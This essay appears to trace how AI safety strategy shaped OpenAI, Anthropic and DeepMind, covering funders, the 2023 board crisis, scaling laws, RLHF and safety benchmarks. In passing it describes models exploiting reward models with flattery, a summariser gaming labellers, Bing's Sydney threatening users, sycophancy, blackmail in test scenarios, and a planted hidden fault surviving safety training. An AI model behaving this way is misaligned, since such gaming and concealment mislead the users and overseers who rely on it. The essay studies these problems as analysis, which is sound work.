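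Even with better preparation, the directors would still have faced employees who held valuable stakes in the company and had an offer from Microsoft.

The crisis tested the board's general ability to oversee the company, since the directors were not trying to stop a particular dangerous model. Toner said there was "no one single cause" for the firing, and cited concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Altman disputed the accusations and told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. Whoever was right, the directors could not enforce their choice of chief executive, which is the most basic decision a board makes.

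Toner and McCauley left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the kind of safety experience the two had. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved both her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and the team working on how to keep very capable AI under human control.

### Anthropic's safety-minded investors

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz also took part, and reportedly believed that Anthropic had a policy of not pushing the frontier forward. Some employees later said that the company had never explicitly committed to this. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave heavily to AI safety, later invested about $500 million, four times as much as the first round had raised, but his shares carried no votes. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold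 the shares to repay creditors, so the stake did not remain with a friendly shareholder.

Tallinn saw the danger at the time. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up the race. He declined a board seat and argued that it should go to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who he thought would represent his worries well. Muehlhauser left the board in 2024.

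By April 2023 Tallinn thought that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded, had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he was disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded did not sign it. Anthropic said that its policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered it by far the most safety-conscious laboratory he had seen, but was not sure that it, or anyone, should be building such systems.

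Three years later, Tallinn told the physicist Steve Hsu, on Hsu's podcast, that each stakeholder had "less and less voice" as Anthropic grew, and that it was hard even to follow events from outside the San Francisco area. Anthropic had just held back its Mythos model. Tallinn welcomed the decision as the first serious example of a company restraining itself, but said he had played no direct part in it. He also said he didn't think he could make a company do something it didn't want to do.

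Tallinn doubts that his money made AI arrive much sooner. He has written that prominent founders raise funds easily and that Anthropic could have got as much from ordinary venture capitalists. He concedes that having investors known to care about safety may have helped it recruit at first. He has also said he invested because his shares would gain value if AI advanced quickly, which is when his donations to AI safety would be most needed. This is a better argument than the one about influence, because it holds even if he has no influence over Anthropic. But it still depends on the donations doing more good than the investment does harm, and it gives him a financial interest in the rapid AI progress he fears.

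### The same argument in 2026

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. He brought expertise and a reputation rather than money. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he warned that people could permanently lose control of AI, and put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three years. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it responded as the situation required.

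Christiano has some advantages over the directors of 2023. His committee has the authority to halt the release of a model, and OpenAI must give California's attorney general advance notice of material changes to that authority. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* adds that state attorneys general are entitled to meet regularly with the nonprofit's board and OpenAI's senior staff. A regulator can therefore notice if the committee loses its powers. Delaying one release is also a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, so employees are less likely to revolt over it.

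Commenters on the statement pointed out remaining weaknesses. Nine people, including Altman, sat on both the nonprofit's board and the company's, so most of the overseers were also responsible for the business. Halting a release does nothing about a model that becomes dangerous during training or internal use at OpenAI. Christiano himself is most worried about AI systems that speed up AI research, which a company can run without releasing anything.

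The harshest critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that the connection to OpenAI had made safety researchers act with less integrity and that Christiano was giving up the freedom to speak honestly about AGI companies. Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. Others raised a non-disparagement agreement from when he had previously left OpenAI. He confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and had not addressed it publicly, and said he no longer held any OpenAI shares. At least one commenter who had raised the concern found his explanation reasonable.

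### What a funder could have checked

A funder could have estimated its leverage by asking what the laboratory would lose if the funder withdrew. In 2017, OpenAI would have lost $10 million a year and some prestige, and its founders were already discussing how to raise far more. In 2021, by Tallinn's own account, Anthropic would have lost money that others would gladly have replaced. These losses suggest that neither funder would have much leverage a few years later, when both companies would need billions.

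Legal rights can outlast this kind of leverage, so the terms of the grant deserved more attention than its size. Open Philanthropy could have asked for the right to name Karnofsky's successor, direct access to staff and test results, and a rule that the board must approve major releases. It could also have funded only safety research, as OpenAI first suggested, which would have added less to capabilities. Instead, it planned to ask after three years whether OpenAI seemed to be a force for good, or whether its own involvement was helping. Those questions were sensible, but the plan did not define what would count as failure, and by then OpenAI would already have benefited from the money and the endorsement.

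It was harder to foresee that the employees would be an obstacle. A board that dismisses a chief executive cannot make several hundred people work for his replacement. Safety-minded funders had helped OpenAI recruit talented people, and almost all of those recruits sided with Altman in November 2023.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour. His refusal probably did not reduce Anthropic's funding, since others had money to invest, but it let him criticise the company without having a stake in its success.

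## Building larger models so that safety could be studied on them

Safety researchers at OpenAI had a more practical reason than its founders and funders for wanting more capable AI. They thought the most promising safety methods depended on people talking to an AI system, judging its answers and correcting it. Nobody could test such methods on a system that could barely hold a conversation, and strong language models didn't exist yet, so the researchers concluded that they should help build them.

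Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, made this argument to Karen Hao in 2019. He wanted a model that people could give feedback to and that was strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". In a broader version that Hao also reports, Amodei said nobody knew what AGI would look like or when it would come, so OpenAI looked for systems that posed some of the same difficulties. If OpenAI could handle those, it would be more or less ready for "the bigger leagues".

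### From backflips to GPT-3

In 2017 one of Amodei's teams began training AI on human preferences, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. Amodei wanted to move on to language, but GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model, was too limited. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the same problem, told Sebastian Mallaby that the researchers struggled for a while to make language models obey instructions, then thought, "let's just make the language models stronger".

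Amodei says he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, but let a few news outlets try a demonstration. According to Fortune (2025), critics, including many academics, thought the danger was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane found that outsiders had reproduced GPT-2 within four to seven months.

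Amodei led an effort to train GPT-3 across 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. According to Ngo's *What just happened?*, Amodei justified this partly by saying that safety research needed it, but was probably also trying to increase OpenAI's lead over China. OpenAI had also wanted to get ahead of Google since 2017. It might well have built GPT-3 without the safety argument, though perhaps more slowly and without some of the people who did the work.

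OpenAI's safety researchers disagreed about scaling up GPT-2. Paul Christiano says he did not support it, and Ngo's understanding is that he opposed it inside the company while Irving backed it. Christiano had also argued publicly against the idea that meaningful safety work must wait until people know more about what powerful AI will look like, and Ngo thinks the case for scaling relied on a similar idea. But Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there, so outsiders had no way of knowing about the disagreement.

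### What the scaling laws predicted

The scaling laws of January 2020 made larger models look like a dependable investment. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and measured their loss, or average prediction penalty. When a model had enough text and training, its loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

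Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that only encode vocabulary and word position), and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. In a power law, multiplying N by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount. For instance, doubling a model's size multiplies its loss by 0.95.

The formula gives a loss of about 2.3 for a model the size of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and about 1.6 for one the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion. A loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gives the correct next fragment a probability of about 10 per cent, and a loss of 1.6 means about 20 per cent. In the formula, then, making a model more than a hundred times larger roughly doubles the probability it gives the correct fragment. These losses are not the two models' actual scores, because the constants depend on the text and on how the researchers split it up.

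That is a modest improvement. Kaplan and colleagues found an even smaller exponent, 0.05, for computing power, so halving the loss would take about a million times as much of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also cautions that such a law is a local fit to experiments, not a universal theorem.

The scaling laws encouraged spending because they made the return predictable. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of weakening at the upper end, while details such as a network's depth or width barely mattered within a wide range. A company could therefore use cheap small models to forecast the results of an expensive one. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a company with ten times the computing power should make its model about five times larger and train it on nearly twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, on these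 estimates, extra computing power improved a model more when used to increase its size than when used to train it on more text.

However, the laws predicted only the loss, not whether a lower loss would make a model useful enough to sell. GPT-3 provided evidence of that usefulness a few months later by translating, answering trivia questions and correcting grammar after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

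*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes scaling-law results as a major driver of the surge in research and investment. It cites *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), whose co-authors include Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, so some of the evidence for the laws' influence comes from the people who discovered them. But people who regretted that influence gave a similar account. The LessWrong essay *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* describes much worry among safety researchers that the two papers gave others a justification for buying more computing power and would lead to an arms race.

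### Who held the papers back

Ngo used the scaling-laws paper as an example of Amodei's unwillingness to hold back research that would speed up AI. He withdrew the claim after a commenter pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed publication by about six months. The commenter had also heard from a well-placed source some years earlier that Amodei had opposed publishing it at all. Ngo replied that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from his position as team leader and senior author. According to the paper, Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, and Amodei provided guidance throughout.

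Ngo still finds it hard to see how the paper was published if the team's leader opposed it, and suspects that the source was being too charitable. Neither side has much evidence, since one relies on a second-hand report from an unnamed person and the other on a guess from a job title. Nobody in the exchange explained the delay, and a company might wait six months because it feared a race or because it wanted a head start in one.

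The evidence about the GPT-3 paper is better. An OpenAI insider, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, told him that the company delayed the paper because of concerns about AGI. Cameron found the wait stressful because another laboratory might publish first, and admitted that a delay of a few months "doesn't really count". The team also tried to avoid attention by writing "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis. The paper gave little prominence to examples of GPT-3's writing, and OpenAI published no blog post about it.

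At first this seemed to work. Gwern (2022) recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that when the GPT-3 paper appeared in May 2020, people scoffed at the waste of training a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains. But another part of OpenAI was turning GPT-3 into a product. Researchers had built an internal tool that let colleagues try the model, partly to speed up their own work. Staff then realised that it might be good enough to sell, and that a product would help the company's relationship with Microsoft. OpenAI opened it to outside developers in June. By late July, developers were posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software, and Google searches for it spiked.

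OpenAI could have studied GPT-3 without selling access to it, so the needs of safety research do not explain this launch. The service did let academics experiment on the model without getting a copy, and it let OpenAI watch for misuse and block it. But OpenAI's researchers had delayed their paper and made it dull to avoid attention, and the product undid most of the effect of this within two months.

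### Irving takes the argument to DeepMind

Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind, which had given little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2. Its leaders expected AGI to come from agents that learned by acting in simulated worlds. Hassabis thought language alone was of limited value because it lacked "grounding", a connection to the physical world.

Irving had written a paper at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough", and he reproduced it for his new colleagues. He argued that the grounding problem was exaggerated because language contains the knowledge of humans, who are themselves grounded. In Mallaby's account, which Ngo quotes, Irving also knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He could not tell his colleagues this, but he told them they needed to do better.

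In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* dates the finished model to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and rates it as better than GPT-3. DeepMind published its paper on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a year later. The paper has sections on toxic language, bias and dialogue, but the project also took a lot of engineering. Shevlane notes that the paper lists seven contributors for splitting the training into stages across chips and eight for using the hardware efficiently, some of them for both.

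Irving probably brought Gopher forward by months rather than years, since DeepMind would have been responding to GPT-3 by mid-2020 even if it hadn't hired him. Ngo remembers colleagues saying that good safety research required larger language models, but the message Mallaby describes was about falling behind a competitor. The two reasons supported each other, because once OpenAI had GPT-3, a safety researcher at DeepMind could truthfully say that its models were too weak to study the latest problems.

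### Anthropic's laboratory for alignment

Strong language models already existed when Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), used this to support a different version of the argument. It said that alignment researchers used to have an excuse for studying narrow systems or relying on theory, because no general, highly capable AI was available to them. Now they should "tackle alignment directly" by training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic began with simple methods such as prompting, and found that their benefits grew with model size and that they didn't make large models less capable.

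Ngo objects that Anthropic invented an assistant in order to have something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer. He finds it absurd to describe building the predecessor of Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, as tackling alignment directly. He has a point, since helpfulness was one of the three aims and is also what customers pay for. But the results support the original premise. If a safety method works better on larger models, researchers who test it only on small ones may wrongly conclude it isn't worth pursuing.

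### Did safety research need such large models?

Some safety research did need more capable models. In debate, a method Irving proposed, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, so both must be able to argue well. Research on checking answers that people cannot easily verify needs a model that can produce such answers. Sam Marks of Anthropic also defends trying simple methods on these models before ambitious ones. He argues that if debate seemed to work, researchers who had never tried plain human feedback could not tell whether the debate itself had helped.

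Other safety research did not need a model as large as GPT-3. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, also worked on small language models. OpenAI later found that its evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way, which was smaller than GPT-2, to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without the training, although the smaller model may have learned the tastes of those particular evaluators. Researchers have also learned how networks work internally by studying tiny models that suddenly master a piece of arithmetic during training.

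A safety team that needs strong models to study also doesn't have to build the strongest one in the world, publish a formula for building better ones, or sell access to it. OpenAI could have spent longer studying models of GPT-2's size, or kept GPT-3 for research. That would have been difficult, but for commercial reasons, since the company had spent millions of dollars on training and needed investors.

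Building strong models early may not give researchers more time to study them. A commenter on Ngo's essay made roughly this point. Suppose one model would have appeared in 2022 and a more dangerous successor in 2025, giving researchers three years to learn from the first before the second arrived. If safety-minded scaling brings both forward by two years, researchers still have three years between the models but lose two years of preparation. They gain study time only if the first model comes forward by more than the second. The scaling laws made that less likely, because every company could use them to work out how to get from one model to the next.

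The argument also applies again to each new model, because each may behave in ways that earlier ones did not. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who worries about AGI, told Shevlane that most researchers had thought scaling was silly before GPT-3, and that this had helped slow capabilities down. He called OpenAI's decision to change that "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". Yet once GPT-3 existed, he helped lead EleutherAI, a research collective, in building an open copy of it, because he thought safety researchers without much money needed to study it. EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters in 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022.

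A laboratory could guard against this by saying in advance what size of model each experiment requires and what result would make it stop. Amodei's reported statements contain no such limit. Irving later left DeepMind to work for the British government's AI Security Institute. He wrote that he had hoped the safety benefits of technical work in laboratories would outweigh the risk of speeding up AI. He still thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but had found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

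### Language models or game-playing agents

Ngo remembers people at DeepMind also arguing for accelerating language models because they were a safer path to AGI than the company's own approach. A game-playing agent learns by trial and error to do whatever raises its score. One DeepMind team worked for a time on a virtual world called Gaia, where agents were supposed to become intelligent by hunting and eating one another, as animals had. A language model learns first by imitating human writing, so it picks up human ideas about how to behave, and it can work through a problem in words that people can read.

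Marks thinks this argument has held up well. He thinks the choice of language models is probably a large part of why current models mostly don't do damage, and why their written reasoning roughly shows what they are doing.

Ngo doubts that the people who made the argument believed it. If they feared reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind game-playing agents, they had a strong reason not to pioneer its use on language models. Yet alignment researchers at all three companies scaled up language models and then did that. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because someone could consistently think that a little reinforcement learning on top of human imitation is safer than training an agent from scratch. But such a person should also have become more worried as developers used more reinforcement learning.

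A safer route can still be a worse choice if it gets to AGI much sooner. As far as Ngo knows, nothing came of Gaia, and he now thinks that language models were a crucial bottleneck and that working on them therefore advanced AI directly. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* considers whether scaling might have drawn money away from more dangerous approaches, such as reverse-engineering part of the brain, but puts the chance that transformers, the networks behind language models, would delay AGI at only about 20 per cent. The safety advantage of language models was a good reason for a laboratory already building game-playing agents to switch to them, but a much weaker reason to make them larger as fast as possible.

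## Alignment methods that became products: RLHF and ChatGPT

Safety researchers at OpenAI wanted stronger language models partly so they could train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Few other pieces of alignment research have had such an obvious commercial use, and RLHF's developers and critics have argued about it in unusual detail.

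### How RLHF works

People can often recognise a good result that they could not specify. Most people can pick the better of two backflips, for example, though nobody has a formula for a graceful one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) turned such choices into a training signal. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to choose. One network learned to predict their choices, and a second network, which controlled a simulated robot, learned to do whatever the first one scored highly.

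*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version of RLHF that produced InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking supplied many pairwise comparisons, up to 36 when there were nine replies.

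The researchers used these comparisons to fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a number, r. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where log is the natural logarithm and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any difference in reward into a probability. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the reward model gives reply A 1.2 and reply B 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model expects people to prefer A 73 per cent of the time. If the labeller does prefer A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller prefers B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training changes the reward model more sharply to bring B's number up and A's down. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

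In the last step, the researchers train the language model to raise

r(reply) − β × log(p(reply) / p₀(reply))

where p is the probability the model now gives the reply, p₀ is the probability it gave before this step, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from that starting point. The penalty is necessary because a reward model is only an estimate of what people like, and a language model that chases its score alone will find replies that exploit its mistakes. With β at 0.1, suppose that reply A has become ten times as likely as it was at the start. Its total is 1.2 − 0.1 × 2.3, or 0.97. A piece of flattering nonsense might fool the reward model into giving it 3.0, but if the language model would have to make it ten billion times as likely, its total is 3.0 − 0.1 × 23, or 0.7. The ordinary answer wins.

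### Christiano's reason for developing it

In 2015 Paul Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align a powerful system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it to take the highly rated ones. He also expected problems with simple versions of this, because people might be unable to judge the consequences of a very capable system's actions, and a system could behave well until it was strong enough to do irreversible harm.

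He was more interested in methods that might fix these problems, such as iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to judge work they could not judge alone. But as he recounts in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no interest in how it might fail later. He worked on RLHF to show that the basic approach was practical and to get people working on its flaws.

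In the 2017 experiments, contractors gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the system did, and most of the standard tasks needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. Training the system to do a backflip took about an hour. Christiano and colleagues, who included Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, cited worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. They also wrote that being able to train systems on goals that are hard to specify would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". The method's commercial use was visible from the start, in the same few paragraphs as the safety motive.

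Christiano also argues, in defence of RLHF, that a field makes progress by solving real problems one at a time. It is hard to persuade people to work on RLHF's subtle failures when nobody has built it and language models still have cruder faults. Methods such as debate use the same components as RLHF, especially a reward model learned from costly human judgments.

He concedes that he misjudged when debate and similar methods would start working. He had expected them to work on one of GPT-3's smaller versions, and was off by about two orders of magnitude in model size. He says researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods better suited to small models. He considers this the best argument that his work had little impact. It also weakens his case that doing RLHF early was worth some acceleration, since the main intended benefit was an earlier start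 on the work that followed.

### From summaries to ChatGPT

In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford tried RLHF on an older type of language model and found the results too weak to pursue. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which applied RLHF to GPT-2 in 2019. The team's summariser mostly copied whole sentences from the text. Labellers liked this, perhaps because they could easily check that copied sentences were accurate. This was an early example of a model learning to produce what its labellers liked.

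Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. In 2020 the team trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and labellers preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people. Christiano says the method now seemed "production-ready", and some of the alignment researchers on his team began applying it to OpenAI's products themselves.

In December 2021, OpenAI introduced WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to answer questions by searching the web and citing what it found. The best version learned to imitate human demonstrations, then generated many answers and kept the one scored highest by a reward model trained on human preferences. It didn't use reinforcement learning, which matters for the later dispute about whether that step was necessary.

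In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its paid service for developers. It released ChatGPT ten months later, describing it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained in nearly the same way but on conversations in which labellers wrote both sides. Anyone could use ChatGPT for free on a website. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

Two other laboratories were building similar assistants. Anthropic published work on one in April 2022. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that RLHF made small models somewhat worse at standard tests but improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. At those sizes, the alignment method also increased capabilities as usually measured. DeepMind described its own assistant, Sparrow, in September 2022. Labellers judged which replies they preferred and tried to make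 Sparrow break one of 23 rules, which included bans on giving medical advice and pretending to be human. They succeeded 8 per cent of the time. Irving was one of the project's leaders. DeepMind did not release Sparrow to the public.

### The small model that labellers preferred

InstructGPT's best-known result is that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of it to the full-sized GPT-3, but this comparison was indirect. Labellers compared each model's replies with those of a third model, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations but not on preferences. The small InstructGPT beat this third model more often than the original GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues also compared the largest InstructGPT with GPT-3 directly. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's replies 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a few well-chosen examples in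 its prompt.

The researchers hired new labellers, who had produced none of the training data, to check whether the model had merely learned the tastes of the original ones. The new group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original group. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had been trained on 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6 per cent of the time. So the result does not depend on a few individuals' quirks. But the new labellers came from the same contracting firms, and the researchers chose the prompts, most of which came from customers already using early versions of InstructGPT. The researchers acknowledge that they aligned the model to their own preferences and those of their labellers and customers, rather than to human values in general.

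Some of the improvements were in safety. When working from a given text, InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3, 21 per cent of the time against 41. When asked to be respectful, it produced about a quarter fewer toxic replies than GPT-3. But when asked to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3, because the researchers had prioritised helpfulness to the user in training. They considered the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation. Customers pay for alignment in the sense of a model doing what the user wants, but this also makes the model more dangerous when the user wants something harmful.

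Training the largest InstructGPT with RLHF took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective at the time than training larger ones. But a company that can make any model far more useful for an extra 2 per cent has more reason to build the next one, because each new model will earn more. This incentive runs counter to the паper's advice, which suggests a reason to spend less on scale and which someone worried about acceleration might welcome.

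### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

OpenAI improved the underlying model considerably between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so Oliver Habryka overstated the case when he wrote, in reply to Christiano, that RLHF was approximately the only difference between them. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to factors other than RLHF: OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users and made it easy for anyone to try, and the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF.

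The best available test compares two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained only the second with the full RLHF procedure and released it a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another commenter had tried to hold convincing conversations with the older model and found it unimpressive, but he thought ChatGPT was much better at dialogue on the day it came out. Neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have used different pretraining data for the two models. OpenAI had also used human feedback on the older model, training it to imitate the replies that people rated highest. The comparison therefore shows at most what the reinforcement learning step added, and provides little evidence about what would have happened if nobody had thought of training on human ratings.

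Habryka's best evidence came in February 2023, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method after RLHF had produced something "economically unviable". Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, a stronger model than ChatGPT's, which suggests that the problem was not lack of capability.

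But another commenter thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's unreleased chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither had been trained with the full RLHF procedure. Within days, Microsoft also limited conversations to five turns, a cruder remedy that kept the product running but made it less useful.

A third commenter suggested that RLHF may do little to improve a model's best replies and much more to prevent its worst ones. This would explain why Christiano saw only modest differences on ordinary tasks, while Habryka saw a difference between a product a large company could sell and one it could not. If the commenter is right, RLHF's commercial contribution to ChatGPT was mostly to reduce bad replies, which is also what a safety researcher would want from it.

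Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether someone else would soon have developed RLHF. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had convinced him that it was removing a commercial obstacle. As evidence, Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at laboratories with no connection to Christiano. The parallel projects don't provide this, because former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic and Irving had brought his experience to DeepMind. LaMDA is better evidence for Christiano, since Google had made a fluent chatbot without RLHF. Researchers had also been training systems on human preferences for years before 2017, though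 on much simpler tasks.

Habryka complained that people had defended RLHF both as work that would otherwise not happen and as work that someone would do anyway. Christiano's position is consistent, because he always expected others to do it eventually and valued doing it before it mattered commercially. But an earlier start helps companies as well as safety researchers, and by late 2022 OpenAI had five years of experience with a method its product team needed. RLHF probably led to a dependable chatbot somewhat sooner, though other methods could have produced an adequate one before long. Habryka's and Christiano's estimates of ChatGPT's overall effect, measured in weeks, were always fairly close.

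### Do safety scores measure safety?

If alignment work often makes models more useful, a model's rising safety scores may mostly reflect its general improvement. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. They gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score based on its results on 12 tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capabilities, from 100 per cent for identical rankings to −100 per cent for reversed ones.

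| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Gives replies that an AI judge, imitating people, rates highly | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Gives replies that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Resists prompts people wrote to defeat its safeguards | Human jailbreaks | −31% |
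| Does not just agree with the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5 per cent between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing. They define "safetywashing" as presenting general improvement as progress on safety, and recommend that developers of new safety tests report how closely scores correlate with capability.

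This evidence is useful for judging tests, but less useful for judging research. The correlations compare different models, so they cannot show what RLHF does to any one of them. A property can also be important for safety and improve with scale, and researchers might then reasonably leave it to improve by itself. The results for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are the most relevant to RLHF, because a reward model is trained to predict human preferences and people tend to prefer cleverer answers. A developer's report that users like its latest model is therefore very little evidence about safety.

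More recent studies mostly look at what models do rather than what they know, and find weaker links. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous options while carrying out tasks, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on a public leaderboard similar to Chatbot Arena. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top for user preference but was among the worst for dangerous choices. Claude 4 Sonnet also rated highly and did much better on safety.

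*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared about 20 models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour. Models with higher scores were better at completing customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60), worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), and barely different at resisting jailbreaks (0.08). With about 40 models, the last two correlations were −0.16 and 0.34, so neither is stable enough to support a general rule.

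Studies disagree about whether larger models are safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports no general correlation between a model's size and its resistance to attack, and finds that several families get worse as they grow. *aiXamine* (2026) finds improvement up to about 4 billion parameters and little after that, and reports that the developer's choice of alignment training matters more than scale. Such disagreements may arise partly because safety consists of several properties. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety tests on up to 192 models and needed three factors to account for the results: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

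Canale asks how much more training a model needs to meet a fixed safety standard as it grows, which is closer to the question of differential progress. In small experiments on models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. Correcting risky attitudes took about three times the effort in a model ten times larger. But a hidden fault that he had planted survived general safety training at four of the five sizes. On this evidence, the effort needed to fix some visible faults grows more slowly than the model, but scale does not reliably help with faults that nobody knows to look for.

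### The climber and the chalk

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that a safety method could do harm even if it works. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse. They think AI may be in the same position. If a serious failure (something like an event that kills at least 10,000 people) is bound to happen, safety measures make the expected outcome worse, because they let systems become more powerful before they fail, and more powerful systems do more damage.

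RLHF fits this pattern quite well. Sydney's threats were a small, public failure by a weak system that made people worry about AI. Using RLHF to remove such behaviour lets companies deploy stronger models more widely while less visible problems remain. In response to a similar complaint, Christiano argues that refusing to use RLHF would not force companies to look for deeper solutions. He expects they would patch the faults in cruder ways or adopt RLHF later.

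The argument depends heavily on what happens after a failure. As an invented example, suppose a company releases three systems in turn that would do 1, 10 and 100 units of damage if they failed, and that the world stops developing AI after the first failure.

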